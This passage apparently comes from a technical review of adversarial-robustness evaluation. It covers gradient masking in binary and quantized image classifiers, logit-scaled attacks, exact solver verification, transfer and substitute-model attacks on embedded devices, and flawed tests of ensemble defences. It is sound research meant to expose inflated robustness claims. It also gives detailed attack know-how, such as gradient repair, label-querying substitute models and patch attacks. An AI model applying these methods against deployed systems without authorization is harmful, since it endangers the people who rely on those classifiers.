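Galloway and colleagues suspected this and compared their plain binary networks to defensive distillation in the paper's abstract. Their transferred attack is the best evidence for it. The transferred images fooled the plain binary network itself and cut its accuracy to half of what it was under the direct attack, so the network that had looked the most robust was the least robust of the three. Comparing the two binary networks would not be enough, because the team trained them separately and one might really have been more robust.

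The team also suspected a form of masking that a scalar cannot remove. In a toy network that learned the logical AND of two inputs, binarizing a hidden layer left a reasonable decision boundary but gave the gradient sharp edges and peaks, which they thought helped binary networks against iterative attacks. After 1,000 steps of the strong attack by Carlini and Wagner, plain binary networks kept 19% accuracy, while full-precision networks had fallen to zero much earlier. A network that redrew the weights of one layer at random on every run kept 38%. That result is weak evidence of robustness, because each step of the attack used a single random draw, and the standard way to attack that kind of defence is to average the gradient over many draws.

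The paper's final claim was narrower. The team reported that binarization itself gave no substantial gain against one-step attacks, and they based their case for robustness to iterative attacks mainly on the random weights.

### One number that restores the gradient

In *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks*, Gupta and Ajanthan (2022) studied larger networks, such as ResNet-18 and VGG-16, on CIFAR-10. They binarized either the weights alone or both weights and activations. They attacked with PGD, which took 20 steps and could change each colour value by up to 8 of 256 brightness levels.

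PGD reduced the full-precision networks to almost zero accuracy. VGG-16 with binary weights and activations kept 78.01% accuracy, and 59.26% when the researchers ran the attack from 20 random starting points and counted an image as robust only if all 20 attempts failed. ResNet-18 with binary weights kept 26.98% with one start and 17.91% with 20. The extra attempts made the attack stronger, but not nearly strong enough to show how vulnerable the networks were.

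The repair follows from writing out the gradient. Suppose the attacker multiplies all the logits $z$ by a positive number $\beta$ before applying the softmax. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image $x$ is then

$$\nabla_x\mathcal{L}=\underbrace{\big(p(\beta)-y\big)^{\!\top}}_{\text{error signal}}\;\cdot\;\underbrace{\beta}_{\text{scale}}\;\cdot\;\underbrace{J}_{\text{Jacobian}},\qquad J=\frac{\partial z}{\partial x}.$$

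Here $p(\beta)$ is the list of class probabilities after scaling, and $y$ is a list with 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. The Jacobian $J$ gives how fast each logit changes with each pixel. Scaling does not change the order of the logits, so any image that fools the scaled network also fools the original.

A very large $\beta$ pushes the probability of the predicted class to 1, and the error signal disappears, as it already had for many images in these binary networks without scaling. A $\beta$ close to zero also makes the gradient vanish, because $\beta$ is a factor in it. The attack weakens well before that point, because as the probabilities even out, the gradient gives all nine wrong classes similar weight instead of concentrating on the closest rival. This probably explains why a fixed $\beta$ of 0.1 made PGD worse on an adversarially trained full-precision network, which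 kept 61.27% accuracy under attack, compared with 48.73% without scaling.

Gupta and Ajanthan chose $\beta$ in two ways. One method looks at the singular values of the Jacobian, which measure how much it stretches or shrinks changes in different directions, and sets $\beta$ to 1 divided by their mean. For ResNet-18 with binary weights the mean was 35.3, compared with 8.1 at full precision, which gives a $\beta$ of about 0.03. A further condition keeps the probability of the correct class at least $\rho$ below 1. If there are $d$ classes and the highest logit exceeds the lowest by $\gamma$, the worst case has every wrong class at the bottom. The probability of the correct class is then $1/(1+(d-1)e^{-\beta\gamma})$, so it is enough that

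$$\beta<\frac{1}{\gamma}\,\ln\frac{(d-1)(1-\rho)}{\rho}.$$

With ten classes and $\rho=0.01$, the limit is about $6.8/\gamma$. The exact value of $\rho$ hardly matters. On a network with binary weights, accuracy under PGD was 9.61% when $\rho$ was $10^{-15}$, 0.04% at $10^{-9}$ and 0% at every larger value tested.

The other method tries 100 values of $\beta$ for each image and keeps the one that makes the gradient most sensitive to small changes in the image. Both methods are fast. The scaled FGSM attacks took 0.016 and 0.093 seconds per image, compared with 0.015 seconds for ordinary FGSM.

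The table shows what scaling by the first method did, alongside the Square Attack, which searches without gradients.

| Accuracy on CIFAR-10 (%) | Clean | PGD | PGD, 20 starts | Square Attack | Scaled PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, full precision | 94.46 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.00 |
| ResNet-18, binary weights | 93.18 | 26.98 | 17.91 | 0.41 | 0.00 |
| ResNet-18, binary weights and activations | 87.67 | 8.57 | 1.94 | 21.45 | 0.03 |
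| VGG-16, full precision | 93.31 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 2.25 | 0.00 |
| VGG-16, binary weights | 91.53 | 47.32 | 38.49 | 1.98 | 0.00 |
| VGG-16, binary weights and activations | 89.69 | 78.01 | 59.26 | 16.67 | 0.01 |

Practically all of the 78.01% accuracy was due to the attack's search failing. A single scaled FGSM step reduced the same network's accuracy to 15.96%, so one step with a usable gradient lowered accuracy far more than 20 steps from each of 20 starting points with a poor gradient. Gupta and Ajanthan also tried many step sizes for unscaled PGD, and none reduced the binary networks' accuracy to zero; a larger step makes no difference where the gradient is zero.

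In ResNet-18 with binary weights, the gradients contained many exact zeros. The average number of zeros was consistent with the gradient being entirely zero on about a fifth of the images. But when the activations were binary too, the gradients had practically no zeros, and scaling still reduced accuracy from 8.57% to 0.03%. Evidently, a nonzero gradient can still misdirect the attack. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, trace such failures to rounding as well as to numbers too small to store. To fix this, they divide each image's logits by the gap between the top two, then multiply them by a constant chosen to minimize the relative error. This gives every image the same gap, however confident the network was originally.

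### Which warning signs appeared

Gupta and Ajanthan checked for gradient masking before they designed the scaled attacks. Adversarial images made on a full-precision network fooled the binary network more often than images made by attacking it directly, which is one of the five warning signs. They also ran a check from the longer list that Boenisch and colleagues used, and found that extra iterations did not make the attack more successful.

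Two other signs of attack failure were absent. The attack succeeded more often when larger changes to the image were allowed. Gupta and Ajanthan attribute this to PGD's random first step, which can move the image further under a wider limit and cause errors even if the gradient is useless. The one-step attack, FGSM, also did not beat the iterative attack, PGD, on any of their binary networks. On VGG-16 with binary weights and activations, FGSM left 79.92% accuracy and PGD left 78.01%. A tester who ran only these two checks would have missed the problem, although the network's true accuracy under attack was close to zero.

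The Square Attack exposed the problem in most cases. It reduced the accuracy of both networks with binary weights to under 2%, far below what PGD had left. It was less effective when the activations were binary too, and on ResNet-18 it left 21.45%, compared with 8.57% for ordinary PGD. Someone who compared the two attacks on that network would have found the white-box attack stronger, as expected, and might have accepted PGD's figure as accurate. The Square Attack avoids bad gradients, but its search can still miss adversarial images.

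An attack that doesn't use gradients may still be affected by the scaling problem if it relies on the model's probabilities. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, tested this on a language model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. They lowered its softmax temperature, which is the same as multiplying the logits by a large number. Accuracy on unaltered reviews stayed at 88.96%, since no prediction changed, but accuracy under a word-replacement attack rose from 20.42% to 59.29%. When the predicted class nearly always has a probability close to 1, the probabilities cannot be used to identify which replacement has brought the model closer to an error. Normalizing gradients during ordinary training also made the model overconfident, this time by accident, and raised accuracy under attack to 53.03%. Recalibrating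 the temperature before the attack removed most of the apparent robustness.

### Where masking did not occur

Not all binary networks mask their gradients. For ImageNet, developers usually keep the first and last layers at full precision and add scalars to the layers between, because the network would otherwise be too inaccurate. Gupta and Ajanthan found no gradient masking in such networks, and ordinary FGSM and PGD attacks succeeded completely. The added scalars probably have the same effect as the one Galloway and colleagues used on MNIST.

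Milder quantization can leave the gradient almost unchanged. *AERIAL* (2026) reports attacks on 8-bit versions of a network that classifies brain recordings. Accuracy was 22.57% under a direct attack and 22.78% under an attack transferred from the full-precision network. The full-precision network kept 22.83% under direct attack, so the two were about equally vulnerable, and attacks transferred about equally well in both directions. Gupta and Ajanthan expected their method to help with networks of several bits too, but they tested only binary ones.

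Full-precision networks can have the same fault. In *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), the gradient of one published CIFAR-10 defence was zero for almost every pixel until the attackers divided the logits by a constant. Gupta and Ajanthan's scaling also cut the accuracy of a full-precision ResNet-50 under FGSM from 21.64% to 6.08%. A fair comparison therefore has to scale the logits of both models. Sometimes the logits need to be scaled up. *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021) describes an attack that multiplied the logits of another image defence by 10.

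Scaling also made little difference to adversarially trained networks. Under the strongest scaled attack, three networks with binary weights kept between 39% and 42% accuracy and a full-precision network kept about 47%, all less than two points below their accuracy under ordinary PGD. Adversarial training had given these networks real resistance, though binary weights seem to have lowered their accuracy under attack by five to eight points. That loss may depend on network size. When Galloway and colleagues trained their scaled binary networks against PGD, the largest matched full precision under the largest FGSM change (85.6% versus 85%), but the smallest fell well behind (67% versus 80.2%).

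### Exact search on small networks

If scaled PGD reduces a network's accuracy to zero, the network is not robust. When a network keeps 40% accuracy, a better attack might still lower it. For small binary networks, a solver can check this by searching the whole set of permitted perturbations.

Khalil, Gupta and Dilkina (2018), in *Combinatorial Attacks on Binarized Neural Networks*, turned the attack into an integer program, an optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Let $a$ be the sum that reaches a hidden neuron, and let $h$ be 1 if the neuron switches on and 0 if it does not. If $a$ always lies between known bounds $L<0$ and $U>0$, two inequalities describe the neuron:

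$$L\,(1-h)\;\le\; a\;\le\; U\,h.$$

Setting $h=1$ forces $a$ to be at least 0, and setting $h=0$ forces it to be at most 0. With such inequalities for every neuron, the solver searches for the permitted image that maximizes the logit of a chosen wrong class minus the logit of the current one. If this difference is positive, the image is an adversarial example. If the solver finishes and the maximum is negative, no permitted image gives the wrong class a higher logit than the current one. The method uses no gradients or softmax.

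The solver's running time rises very quickly with the size of the network and of the permitted change. With a permitted change of 1% per pixel on MNIST, it took an average of 27 seconds per image for a network with two layers of 100 neurons, and 777 seconds for one with two layers of 200. With larger changes, most runs reached the 1,800-second limit. Khalil and colleagues therefore also wrote a faster method, IProp, which chooses useful activations for the last hidden layer and works backwards one layer at a time to find an image that produces them. IProp gives up the solver's guarantee but can handle larger networks.

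On the small networks, the solver found adversarial images that iterated FGSM missed. FGSM missed them because it took its gradient from a smooth substitute for the network, whose outputs could change quite differently from the real ones as a pixel varied. Softmax saturation cannot be the cause, because this version of FGSM worked directly on the difference between the logits. The failure is closer to the jaggedness that Galloway and colleagues described, and scaling the logits cannot fix it. The problem may be modest in practice, though, because Gupta and Ajanthan found that scaled PGD changed more predictions than IProp at every limit they tried on a binary MNIST network with five hidden layers.

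Other researchers translate the network into Boolean logic and use a solver to check whether any adversarial input exists, an approach that began with *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks* (2017). Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, made this fast enough to measure the true adversarial accuracy of convolutional binary networks on CIFAR-10, partly by training networks that are easy for the solver to check. They trained one network against PGD, using the usual substitute for the sign function's slope. Its accuracy under PGD was 22.79%, but its true adversarial accuracy was only 11.13%, so about half of its apparent robustness came from PGD missing adversarial inputs that existed. When they tuned the substitute during training to make PGD as strong as possible, the two figures were closer, at 24.69% and 20.08%.

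They also compared their binary networks with published results for full-precision networks of the same architectures. The full-precision network had the higher verified accuracy in six of eight comparisons. The binary network led in the other two, but the full-precision network's solver had run out of time on 24.1% and 5.4% of the images, which could more than account for the lead. The networks' training also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of binarization. But it doesn't support the idea that binary networks are inherently more robust.

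Exact results also depend on a correct solver. Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks*, built one that writes out a proof for a separate program to check. On a standard benchmark, their system produced a checked proof for 124 of the 125 problems that had no adversarial input. While building it, they found that a bug in their solver had produced false conclusions about the neurons.

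## Attacks carried from full-precision to low-bit image classifiers

Exact search is practical only for small networks, so testers of larger quantized classifiers have to rely on attacks that can miss adversarial examples. Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre (2019), in *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks*, ran both direct and transferred attacks on the same set of networks. They trained classifiers at 32 bits and at one, two, three and four bits on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. At each low bit width, they trained one version with only the weights quantized and another with both weights and activations quantized. On clean CIFAR-10 images, the full-precision network was 89% accurate. The quantized networks reached 87% or 88%, except for the one with one-bit weights and activations, which reached 79%.

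The team ran five attacks. Three of them, FGSM, the basic iterative method (BIM) and SPSA, could change each colour value by up to 3% of the brightness range. BIM is PGD without a random starting point, and SPSA estimates the gradient from the network's outputs instead of computing it directly. Carlini and Wagner's attack has no fixed limit and looks for the smallest change that causes an error. ZOO is a variant of it that also estimates the gradient from outputs.

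| Accuracy under direct attack, CIFAR-10 (%) | FGSM | BIM | Carlini-Wagner | SPSA | ZOO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 12 | 7 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Fully quantized, 1 bit | 66 | 66 | 11 | 16 | 56 |
| Fully quantized, 2 bits | 19 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 83 |
| Fully quantized, 4 bits | 18 | 6 | 5 | 0 | 73 |
| Weight-only, 1 bit | 11 | 7 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Weight-only, 4 bits | 19 | 8 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

At least 50 of the 66 points of accuracy that the fully binary network kept under FGSM and BIM came from search failure, because SPSA left only 16% accuracy within the same limit. Another sign of search failure is that a hundred steps of BIM did no more damage than the single step of FGSM. Carlini and Wagner's attack left 11%, though it had to change the images more than it did for the full-precision network (an average Euclidean distance of 0.78 against 0.58). SPSA and Carlini and Wagner's attack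 both work on logits instead of probabilities, so oversized logits, which Gupta and Ajanthan corrected by scaling, may explain much of the failure of FGSM and BIM.

Weight-only quantization gave no apparent robustness at any bit width. This is the result closest to common practice with language models.

### Gradient-free attacks can fail too

ZOO needs no gradient from the network, yet it barely affected the fully quantized networks. The two-bit network was 87% accurate on clean images and 83% accurate under ZOO. The few images on which ZOO succeeded were probably already close to being misclassified, since ZOO changed them by an average distance of only 0.13, compared with 0.72 on the full-precision network.

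Bernhard and colleagues trace the failure to the way ZOO estimates a slope. It moves one colour value $x_i$ up and down by a small amount $h$ and compares the results:

$$\frac{\partial g}{\partial x_i}\approx\frac{g(x+he_i)-g(x-he_i)}{2h}$$

Here $g$ is the quantity the attack tries to change, and $e_i$ is a step in that one colour value. In a network with quantized activations, $g$ moves in jumps. If the small step pushes no activation across a rounding threshold, both values of $g$ are the same and the estimated slope is zero. If one activation crosses, $g$ might jump by 0.1, and with $h=0.001$ the estimated slope is 50. Neither estimate is a guide to how $g$ would respond to a change large enough to matter. In the networks with only quantized weights, the activations still vary smoothly, and ZOO reduced the accuracy of these networks to zero.

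SPSA also compares outputs at nearby points, but it changes every colour value at once in a random pattern and combines many such trials. Each trial pushes many activations across thresholds, so the combined estimate follows the overall slope of the model's stepped output rather than a single step. Carlini and Wagner's attack avoided the problem by using the straight-through estimator on the backward pass.

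A tester who used ZOO as the only gradient-free check would have concluded that the two-bit network was very robust. A tester can make the same mistake with stronger attacks. *David and Goliath* (Costa and Pinto, 2024) tested small classifiers for microcontrollers, the cheap chips inside sensors and appliances. Each network was trained at full precision, and then its weights and activations were rounded to 16 or 8 bits. On the 8-bit CIFAR-10 network, ZOO left accuracy unchanged at 87.5%. The Square Attack, which tries random changes and keeps those that increase the error, reduced accuracy to 82.3%, compared with 6.1% on the full-precision network.

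When Costa and Pinto tested the 8-bit network on images that the Square Attack had made against the full-precision network, its accuracy fell to 29.9%. The attack run directly on the 8-bit network had missed adversarial images that the transferred attack provided. This is probably because the 8-bit network rounds its output probabilities as well, so small steps towards an error may not change them.

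### Transfer in both directions

Bernhard and colleagues also tested adversarial images made on each of their networks against the others. The table gives some of the results for full precision and full quantization. For Carlini and Wagner's attack, they made images that fooled the network they were made on by a wider margin, since these are more likely to transfer.

| Accuracy on transferred images, CIFAR-10 (%) | FGSM | BIM | Carlini-Wagner | SPSA |
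|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision to 4 bits | 40 | 26 | 32 | 23 |
| Full precision to 2 bits | 41 | 32 | 38 | 28 |
| Full precision to 1 bit | 58 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| 4 bits to full precision | 46 | 32 | 36 | 33 |
| 1 bit to full precision | 82 | 88 | 77 | 81 |

The team calls this transfer poor, which is true compared with direct attacks. BIM images made on the full-precision network reduced the four-bit network's accuracy to 26%, while a direct BIM attack reduced it to 6%. The four-bit network still misclassified about three quarters of the transferred images, so it had little protection against them. On SVHN the gap was wider, with 53% accuracy on transferred images and 10% under direct attack. Testing the four-bit SVHN network only with transferred images would have overstated its robustness by more than 40 percentage points.

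Adversarial images made on the fully binary network had little effect on the full-precision one. BIM images left it at 88% accuracy, one point below its clean accuracy, partly because BIM had mostly failed on the binary network and many of its images fooled neither network. SPSA images are better evidence, because they fooled the binary network most of the time and still left the full-precision network at 81%. *TREND* (2020) reports a strong asymmetry in transfer for networks that round their input images, so a result in one direction is weak evidence about the other.

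Transferred FGSM cut the binary network's accuracy to 58%, while direct FGSM cut it only to 66%. A transferred attack doing more damage than a direct one is one of the five warning signs. Accuracy under FGSM and BIM, direct and transferred, was between 58% and 66% in all four cases. A tester could easily have taken this agreement as confirmation, but the SPSA results show that all four figures were far too high.

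### Rounding and misaligned gradients

Bernhard and colleagues offer two explanations for weak transfer. One, which they call the quantization shift, is that rounding can put an activation's clean and altered values into the same bucket, which erases the attack's effect. For example, if a network rounds activations to whole numbers and an attack raises one from 2.1 to 2.3, both values become 2 and the change disappears. But if the attack raises another from 2.4 to 2.6, the values become 2 and 3, and the change grows from 0.2 to 1.

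If thresholds are 1 apart and clean activations are spread evenly between them, a change of 0.2 crosses a threshold in a fifth of cases, and rounding then enlarges it to 1. Rounding therefore concentrates the attack's effect in a few activations without reducing its average size. A direct attack can target activations close to a threshold, but a transferred attack was tuned to a network with different thresholds or none, so it crosses the low-bit network's thresholds only by chance.

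Whether rounding erases or enlarges an attack's change also depends on how large the change is when it reaches the rounding step. *Defensive Quantization* (Lin, Gan and Han, 2019) measured this after the first layer of a CIFAR-10 network. With 3-bit rounding, the relative difference between clean and altered activations shrank when the attack could move each colour value by up to about 3 of 255 brightness steps, and grew when the limit was higher. Each later layer can amplify the difference again. If each of 28 layers amplified it by 20%, the total would be about 165-fold. A change too small to see in the image can therefore become large enough in later layers that rounding enlarges it.

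In tests by Lin and colleagues, this error amplification outweighed the erasing. Under a direct FGSM attack of 8 steps, accuracy fell from 39.3% at full precision to 30.2% with 5-bit activations and 14.1% with 3-bit activations, although clean accuracy fell by only two points over the same range. They then added a training penalty that discourages layers from stretching differences. In another test, with the penalty and 1-bit activations, accuracy under FGSM rose from 39% to 53%. The penalty seems to have done little against strong attacks, since accuracy rose only from 1% to 4% under PGD and fell from 64% to 50% on PGD images transferred from another network.

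Bernhard and colleagues' other explanation for weak transfer is gradient misalignment. When two networks' gradients point in different directions at the same image, a small step along the first network's gradient raises the second network's loss less than a step of the same length along the second's own gradient would. The ratio of the two increases is the cosine similarity of the gradients. The team found similarities close to zero between their networks, and the lowest involved the fully binary network, where transfer was also weakest.

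That fits, but they had trained every network separately. Two full-precision networks from separate training runs would also have different gradients, and without such a pair for comparison, we can't tell how much of the misalignment comes from rounding. *Quantization Aware Attack* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2023) provides a partial check on ImageNet. It compares the gradients of several ResNet-34 networks with those of 16 target networks of various designs and bit widths. The average similarity was 0.1180 for the 32-bit ResNet-34 and 0.1196 for the 2-bit one, so the bit width made almost no difference. A similarity of 0.12 is small, but it is far above the 0.002 or so that is typical of two random directions in a space with about 268,000 dimensions, the number of colour values in each image.

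### How the choice of attack affects transfer

Costa and Pinto rounded networks after training, so the full-precision and low-bit versions did not come from separate training runs. How well attacks transferred to their 8-bit CIFAR-10 network depended on the attack. DeepFool, which looks for the nearest point where the classifier errs, hardly transferred: it cut accuracy to 6.6% on the full-precision network but left the 8-bit network at 78.4%. AutoAttack, a suite of strong attacks, transferred almost completely, leaving the two networks at 7.1% and 9.8%.

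DeepFool's images may have transferred poorly because DeepFool stops as soon as the image crosses the full-precision network's decision boundary. Rounding moves the boundary slightly, which puts the image back on the correct side. AutoAttack's images were about twice as far from the originals (an average distance of 0.17 against 0.08), so they could stay misclassified after the boundary moved. Gradient misalignment cannot explain the difference, because Costa and Pinto measured a gradient similarity of 0.00 between the full-precision and 8-bit networks, yet AutoAttack, which relies largely on gradients, transferred almost fully. The zero may reflect how they measured similarity more than how the networks differ.

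These figures also weaken one of their main conclusions, that 8-bit networks are more robust because images lie further from a decision boundary. They based it partly on the Boundary Attack, which needs only the predicted label and searches for an error as close to the original image as possible. It found errors at an average distance of 0.19 on the full-precision network and 1.38 on the 8-bit network. But these distances are only upper limits on the distance to the boundary. AutoAttack's transferred images fooled the 8-bit network most of the time at an average distance of 0.17, about an eighth of the Boundary Attack's figure, which suggests that figure was larger mostly because the search was harder.

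Attacks that make large changes to a small area are also less sensitive to rounding. According to *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses* (2025), adversarial patches, which an attacker could print and place in a scene, kept success rates above 70% even against 2-bit networks. On one image transformer, however, rounding from 32 bits to 8 bits reduced a patch attack's success rate from 91.8% to 62.1%.

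### Attackers who have only the full-precision model

A defender could reply that poor transfer is enough protection in practice. The full-precision network may be public while the quantized one sits inside a device, so attackers would have to make their images on the public version. Bernhard and colleagues consider this the most natural scenario for embedded classifiers. Poor transfer did protect their fully binary network, which kept 58% to 64% accuracy on images made on the full-precision network but only 16% when attacked directly with SPSA.

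The protection requires severe quantization and an attacker who can neither query the deployed network nor reproduce it. Mild quantization offers little protection even against such an attacker, as AutoAttack's transfer to 8 bits shows. On ImageNet, Yang and colleagues used a 32-bit ResNet-34 to make images that fooled its 8-bit version 99.2% of the time and its 2-bit version 76.7% of the time. When a developer quantizes a public network with public software, an attacker can do the same and attack the copy directly.

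Bernhard and colleagues tried to strengthen the protection by combining the full-precision network with four fully quantized ones. On CIFAR-10, the ensemble classified an image only if at least four of the five networks agreed, which they did on 87% of clean images. It rejected or correctly classified roughly 40% to 60% of the adversarial images from the full-precision network, depending on the attack. They acknowledge that the defence is useless against an attacker who knows how it works.

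An attacker who doesn't know the target's bit width can prepare for several at once. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a network with 2-bit weights while switching its activations between 2 and 32 bits, and kept switching while they made the adversarial images. For a small residual network, this raised PGD's average success against eleven quantized CIFAR-10 networks from 42.5% to 81.4%. They found that the loss varied less sharply around the adversarial images, which would make the images less sensitive to small differences between networks. Better gradient alignment is probably not the main reason for the improvement, since the similarity between gradients hardly changed in their ImageNet measurements (from 0.118 to 0.125).

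Using a low-precision model can even help an attacker whose model has a different architecture from the target. Adversarial images that Yang and colleagues made on a 2-bit ResNet-34 fooled ResNet-18 networks at six bit widths 93.5% of the time on average, compared with 85.7% for images made on the 32-bit version. Earlier studies had compared networks of the same architecture and concluded that attacks transfer poorly between bit widths.

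An attacker with access to the device doesn't need the original network. In *Breaking TinyML*, Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues (2026) gave an 8-bit CIFAR-10 classifier 50,000 images and recorded only the labels it returned. Collecting those labels would take about half an hour on the fastest chip they tried. They then trained a full-precision substitute on the labels, and its labels matched the device's on about 83% of images. Adversarial images made with PGD on the substitute reduced the 8-bit network's accuracy from 85.3% to 38.0%.

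The same attack reduced the full-precision network's accuracy from 84.8% to 40.2%, making it about as vulnerable as the quantized network, although Huckelberry and colleagues describe the weakness as specific to quantized hardware. On a second pair of networks, which detect whether a picture contains a person, the best substitute attack lowered the 8-bit version's accuracy only from 86.1% to 73.4%. The full-precision version lost about as much, so rounding does not explain why the attack was weaker on this pair.

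## Image defences tested with adaptive attacks that were too weak

After 2018, designers of image defences knew about gradient masking, and many wrote adaptive attacks against their own defences before publishing. False claims of robustness continued because the designer has to work out by guesswork which part of the defence is obstructing the attack's search, and then find a way around it. If the attack fails, either the guess was wrong or the defence works, and the designer hopes that the defence works.

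In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini, Brendel and Madry (2020) re-examined thirteen defences from three leading machine learning conferences and circumvented all of them. Most of the defences' designers had already run attacks that they called adaptive. The team chose the thirteen as teaching examples, so the result does not estimate how often published defences fail. But these were not isolated cases, since Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, count more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective.

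Several errors recur in these evaluations. One is a loss that does not match the attacker's goal. Suppose a defence consists of a classifier and a detector that rejects suspicious images. Let $c(x)$ be the margin by which image $x$ gets a wrong label and $d(x)$ the margin by which it passes the detector. The attack succeeds only if both are positive, that is, if

$$\min\big(c(x),\,d(x)\big)>0.$$

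An attack that maximizes $c(x)+d(x)$ can keep raising the sum by making the classifier more confidently wrong while the detector still rejects the image. Attacking one component at a time fails for a related reason, since it can find one image that fools the classifier and another that passes the detector without finding a single image that does both. Even with a correct loss, an attack can fail if it takes too few steps.

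### An ensemble of quantized networks

One of the thirteen defences, *EMPIR* (Sen, Raghunathan and Ravindran, 2020), used quantization. Galloway and colleagues, among others, had reported that low-precision networks resist attacks better but classify clean images less accurately. *EMPIR* was meant to combine the robustness of low-precision networks with the accuracy of full-precision ones by having networks of different precision vote. Sen and colleagues preferred a version with one full-precision network and two networks with weights and activations of at most 4 bits, which needs less than 25% more memory and computation than the full-precision network alone.

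| Accuracy (%) | Clean | Carlini-Wagner | FGSM | BIM | PGD | Average under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, full precision | 98.87 | 3.69 | 14.32 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 4.92 |
| MNIST, EMPIR | 98.89 | 86.73 | 67.06 | 18.61 | 17.51 | 47.48 |
| CIFAR-10, full precision | 74.54 | 13.38 | 10.28 | 11.97 | 10.69 | 11.58 |
| CIFAR-10, EMPIR | 72.56 | 48.51 | 20.45 | 24.59 | 13.55 | 26.78 |
| ImageNet, full precision | 53.23 | 9.94 | 10.29 | 10.81 | 10.30 | 10.34 |
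| ImageNet, EMPIR | 55.09 | 29.36 | 21.65 | 20.67 | 11.76 | 20.86 |

Sen and colleagues summarized these results as average gains of 42.6, 15.2 and 10.5 percentage points. But an attacker would use the strongest attack available, and including weaker ones in the average raises a defence's score for making attacks fail. If we take the lowest figure in each row instead, the gains are 16.7, 3.3 and 1.8 points.

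Even those gains depend on how the attacks computed their gradient. A vote has no useful slope, because the result stays the same until some network changes its mind. Sen and colleagues therefore averaged the gradients of the networks that had voted for the winning class:

$$g(x)=\frac{1}{|S(x)|}\sum_{i\in S(x)}\nabla_x\mathcal{L}_i(x)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_i$ is the loss of network $i$, and $S(x)$ is the set of networks that currently vote for the winner. These are the votes that the attacker has to change, but $S(x)$ itself changes during the attack. Suppose all three networks label a picture "cat". After a few steps, one of them switches to "dog" and drops out of the average. The next steps follow only the other two gradients, and they may push the network that switched back to "cat". To win the vote, the attacker needs two networks to be wrong at once and to agree on the same wrong label,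 but the gradient $g$ does not steer the attack towards either condition.

A more consistent attack picks one wrong class $t$ and raises its average log-probability across all three networks:

$$\frac{1}{3}\sum_{i=1}^{3}\log p_i(t\mid x)$$

A network that has already switched labels still counts towards the objective, so the attack also optimises to keep it switched, and all three networks move towards the same label. The objective still differs from the vote itself, but it is the same function at every step, so progress accumulates.

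The changing average is probably only part of the explanation. Tramèr and colleagues circumvented EMPIR but did not single out the average as the fault. The low-precision networks may also have had the vanishing gradients that Gupta and Ajanthan later found in binary networks. If so, the premise of the defence was also wrong. Sen and colleagues' evidence for that premise came largely from FGSM on MNIST, where three low-precision networks together kept 56.9% accuracy and three full-precision networks kept 31%. The same test had made Galloway and colleagues' plain binary network look more robust than it was.

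The table contains several hints that the attacks were failing:

- On CIFAR-10, one step of FGSM did more damage to EMPIR than 40 steps of BIM.
- On ImageNet, 5 steps of PGD from a random starting point left 11.76% accuracy, and 40 steps of BIM from the original image left 20.67%, so the gradient at the original image was probably a poor guide.
- Carlini and Wagner's attack has no limit on the size of the change, yet EMPIR kept 86.73% accuracy on MNIST after 50 iterations.
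- The *undefended* CIFAR-10 network kept 10.69% under PGD, although each colour value could move by about 25 of 255 brightness steps. Gupta and Ajanthan's PGD left ordinary networks with practically nothing at 8 steps.

Sen and colleagues also compared EMPIR with PGD-based adversarial training, the defence that had survived in 2018. In their test, it kept only 8.52% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD, less than an undefended network. They had trained it on changes of up to 0.3 of the brightness range, about ten times the usual limit, which was probably too much for the network to learn from. If a known defence looks useless in a new test, the test needs checking before it is used to rank a new defence higher.

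### Ensemble Everything Everywhere

Four years later, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) proposed a much better tested defence in *Ensemble everything everywhere*. It gives the classifier several copies of each image at resolutions from 32×32 down to 4×4, with random noise, shifts and colour changes, an idea they took from the small involuntary movements of the human eye. It also collects a prediction from each of many layers of the network, because they had found that an attack on the final layer leaves the earlier layers mostly unaffected.

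A rule called CrossMax combines the layers' predictions. Let $Z_{ic}$ be the logit that layer $i$ gives to class $c$. CrossMax subtracts each layer's highest logit, so that no layer can dominate by being confident, and then subtracts the highest remaining score for each class:

$$Z'_{ic}=Z_{ic}-\max_{c'}Z_{ic'},\qquad Z''_{ic}=Z'_{ic}-\max_{i'}Z'_{i'c}$$

For each class, it then outputs the third-highest value of $Z''_{ic}$ among the layers (in the released code). An attacker therefore gains little by fooling only one or two layers, however badly. Fort and Lakshminarayanan point out that the layer supplying this value keeps changing as the attack proceeds, and they count this as a strength. But it also means that the gradient passes through a set of components that changes from step to step, which was the problem with the attack on EMPIR.

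They tested the defence with AutoAttack, including its setting for randomized models, and allowed changes of up to 8 brightness steps. The strongest version without adversarial training kept about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. The best published defences scored 73.71% and 42.67% respectively. The 72% came from 128 images, so its standard error is about four percentage points.

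Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defence with its official code. Their version was somewhat smaller than the one that produced the 72% figure, whose models and training code were not public. They attacked 100 images from each dataset and repeated each measurement ten times to allow for randomness.

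| Accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.9 | 64.1 |
| AutoAttack | 61.8 | 47.9 |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0 | 34.6 |
| Same, on a copy without CrossMax, then transferred | 32.6 | 22.2 |
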